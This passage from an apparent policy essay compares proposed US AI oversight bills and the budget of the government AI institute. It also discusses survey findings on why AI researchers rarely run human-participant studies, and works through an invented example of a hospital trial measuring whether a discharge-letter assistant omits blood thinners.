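| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones |
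| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on December 2. It is the only one with formal support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a Democrat, arguing that no industry gets to police itself. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wants "an outside set of eyes" but also room for states such as Utah to set their own safeguards.

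Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so they could examine systems that outsiders never see. But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and they would need staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out about a similar plan that requiring CAISI to approve models has force only if the agency can keep up with every release. CAISI probably couldn't do that on $10 million a year.

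A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how much of the research behind new AI systems is done by existing ones, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A public body would then do, on an ongoing basis, a version of what METR did at Anthropic. All these proposals are mainly about dangerous models, so even a law that put evaluators inside every AI company could leave nobody responsible for finding out whether chatbots help pupils learn.

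### Who has the money and the skill

Studies of people cost far more than tests of models. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for five such trials. Running one every six months, as Luca Righetti proposes, would use 38% of that budget, but only about 5% of the UK institute's.

Researchers lack time as well as money for research with human participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. In every discipline compared, they valued research with human participants more than they practised it. They rated lack of time as the largest barrier (2.6 on a scale from 0, meaning no impact, to 4), followed by funding (2.3) and access to participants (1.8).

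One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, so the abandoned study's budget could have funded 300 of them. That researcher also described a colleague who was running large studies of people but wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a few months' work gives a good result "and then it's done".

Some researchers also think less of human studies. Technical researchers preferred them to alternatives such as automated benchmarks, but by a smaller margin than social researchers did. Some of their doubts are reasonable, since several interviewees criticised existing trials as badly designed, and models can change faster than a team can recruit participants. Other reasons had little to do with evidence. One student's supervisor cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, and a theorist feared that colleagues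 would dismiss human studies as "'woman' research".

The survey probably understates the problem, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, and the people who agreed to interviews were likely to be interested in human research already. About 71% of respondents worked in universities, so the survey doesn't show how common these attitudes are in AI companies.

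The findings suggest that universities could help run trials. They have ethics boards, which many companies and non-profits lack, and people trained for the work. A government could pay for a standing pool of participants and a few permanent trial teams, so that researchers wouldn't have to recruit again whenever a new model came out.

### One question, from data to published finding

No single candidate has to do everything. Suppose 200 hospitals want the assistant that drafts discharge letters, and the question is whether it leaves out blood thinners more often than doctors do (all figures are invented). The work could be divided like this:

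1. The health regulator publishes the question, the analysis plan and a date for the results. It holds a lottery in which 100 hospitals start now and 100 start three months later.
2. The company that makes the assistant marks every letter with the model version and keeps that version fixed for the three months.
3. Each hospital runs the same program on its own records. The program flags any patient who arrived taking a blood thinner but whose letter doesn't mention one.
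4. Pharmacists check the flagged letters without knowing which ones the AI drafted, because doctors sometimes stop the medicine on purpose.
5. A university team combines the hospitals' totals and follows the published plan.
6. The government AI institute reruns the failed cases to look for a cause.
7. The regulator publishes the result on the promised date. The company can correct factual errors beforehand but can't delay publication.

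Each hospital writes 2,000 letters a month, a tenth of them for patients who take blood thinners, so each group produces 60,000 relevant letters in three months. The program flags 760 letters in total, and the pharmacists spend about 127 hours checking them, at ten minutes each. The pharmacists confirm 120 omissions in the hospitals with the assistant and 80 in the others.

The assistant therefore raises omissions by 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 99%. The interval would be somewhat wider if it accounted for similarities between letters from the same hospital. No hospital could have detected this increase alone, since each would expect about one omission in three months with or without the assistant.

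If all 200 hospitals adopted the assistant, there would be an estimated 320 extra omissions a year. The regulator could require a check that compares each letter with the patient's medicine list, then ask the hospitals to run the same program again three months later.
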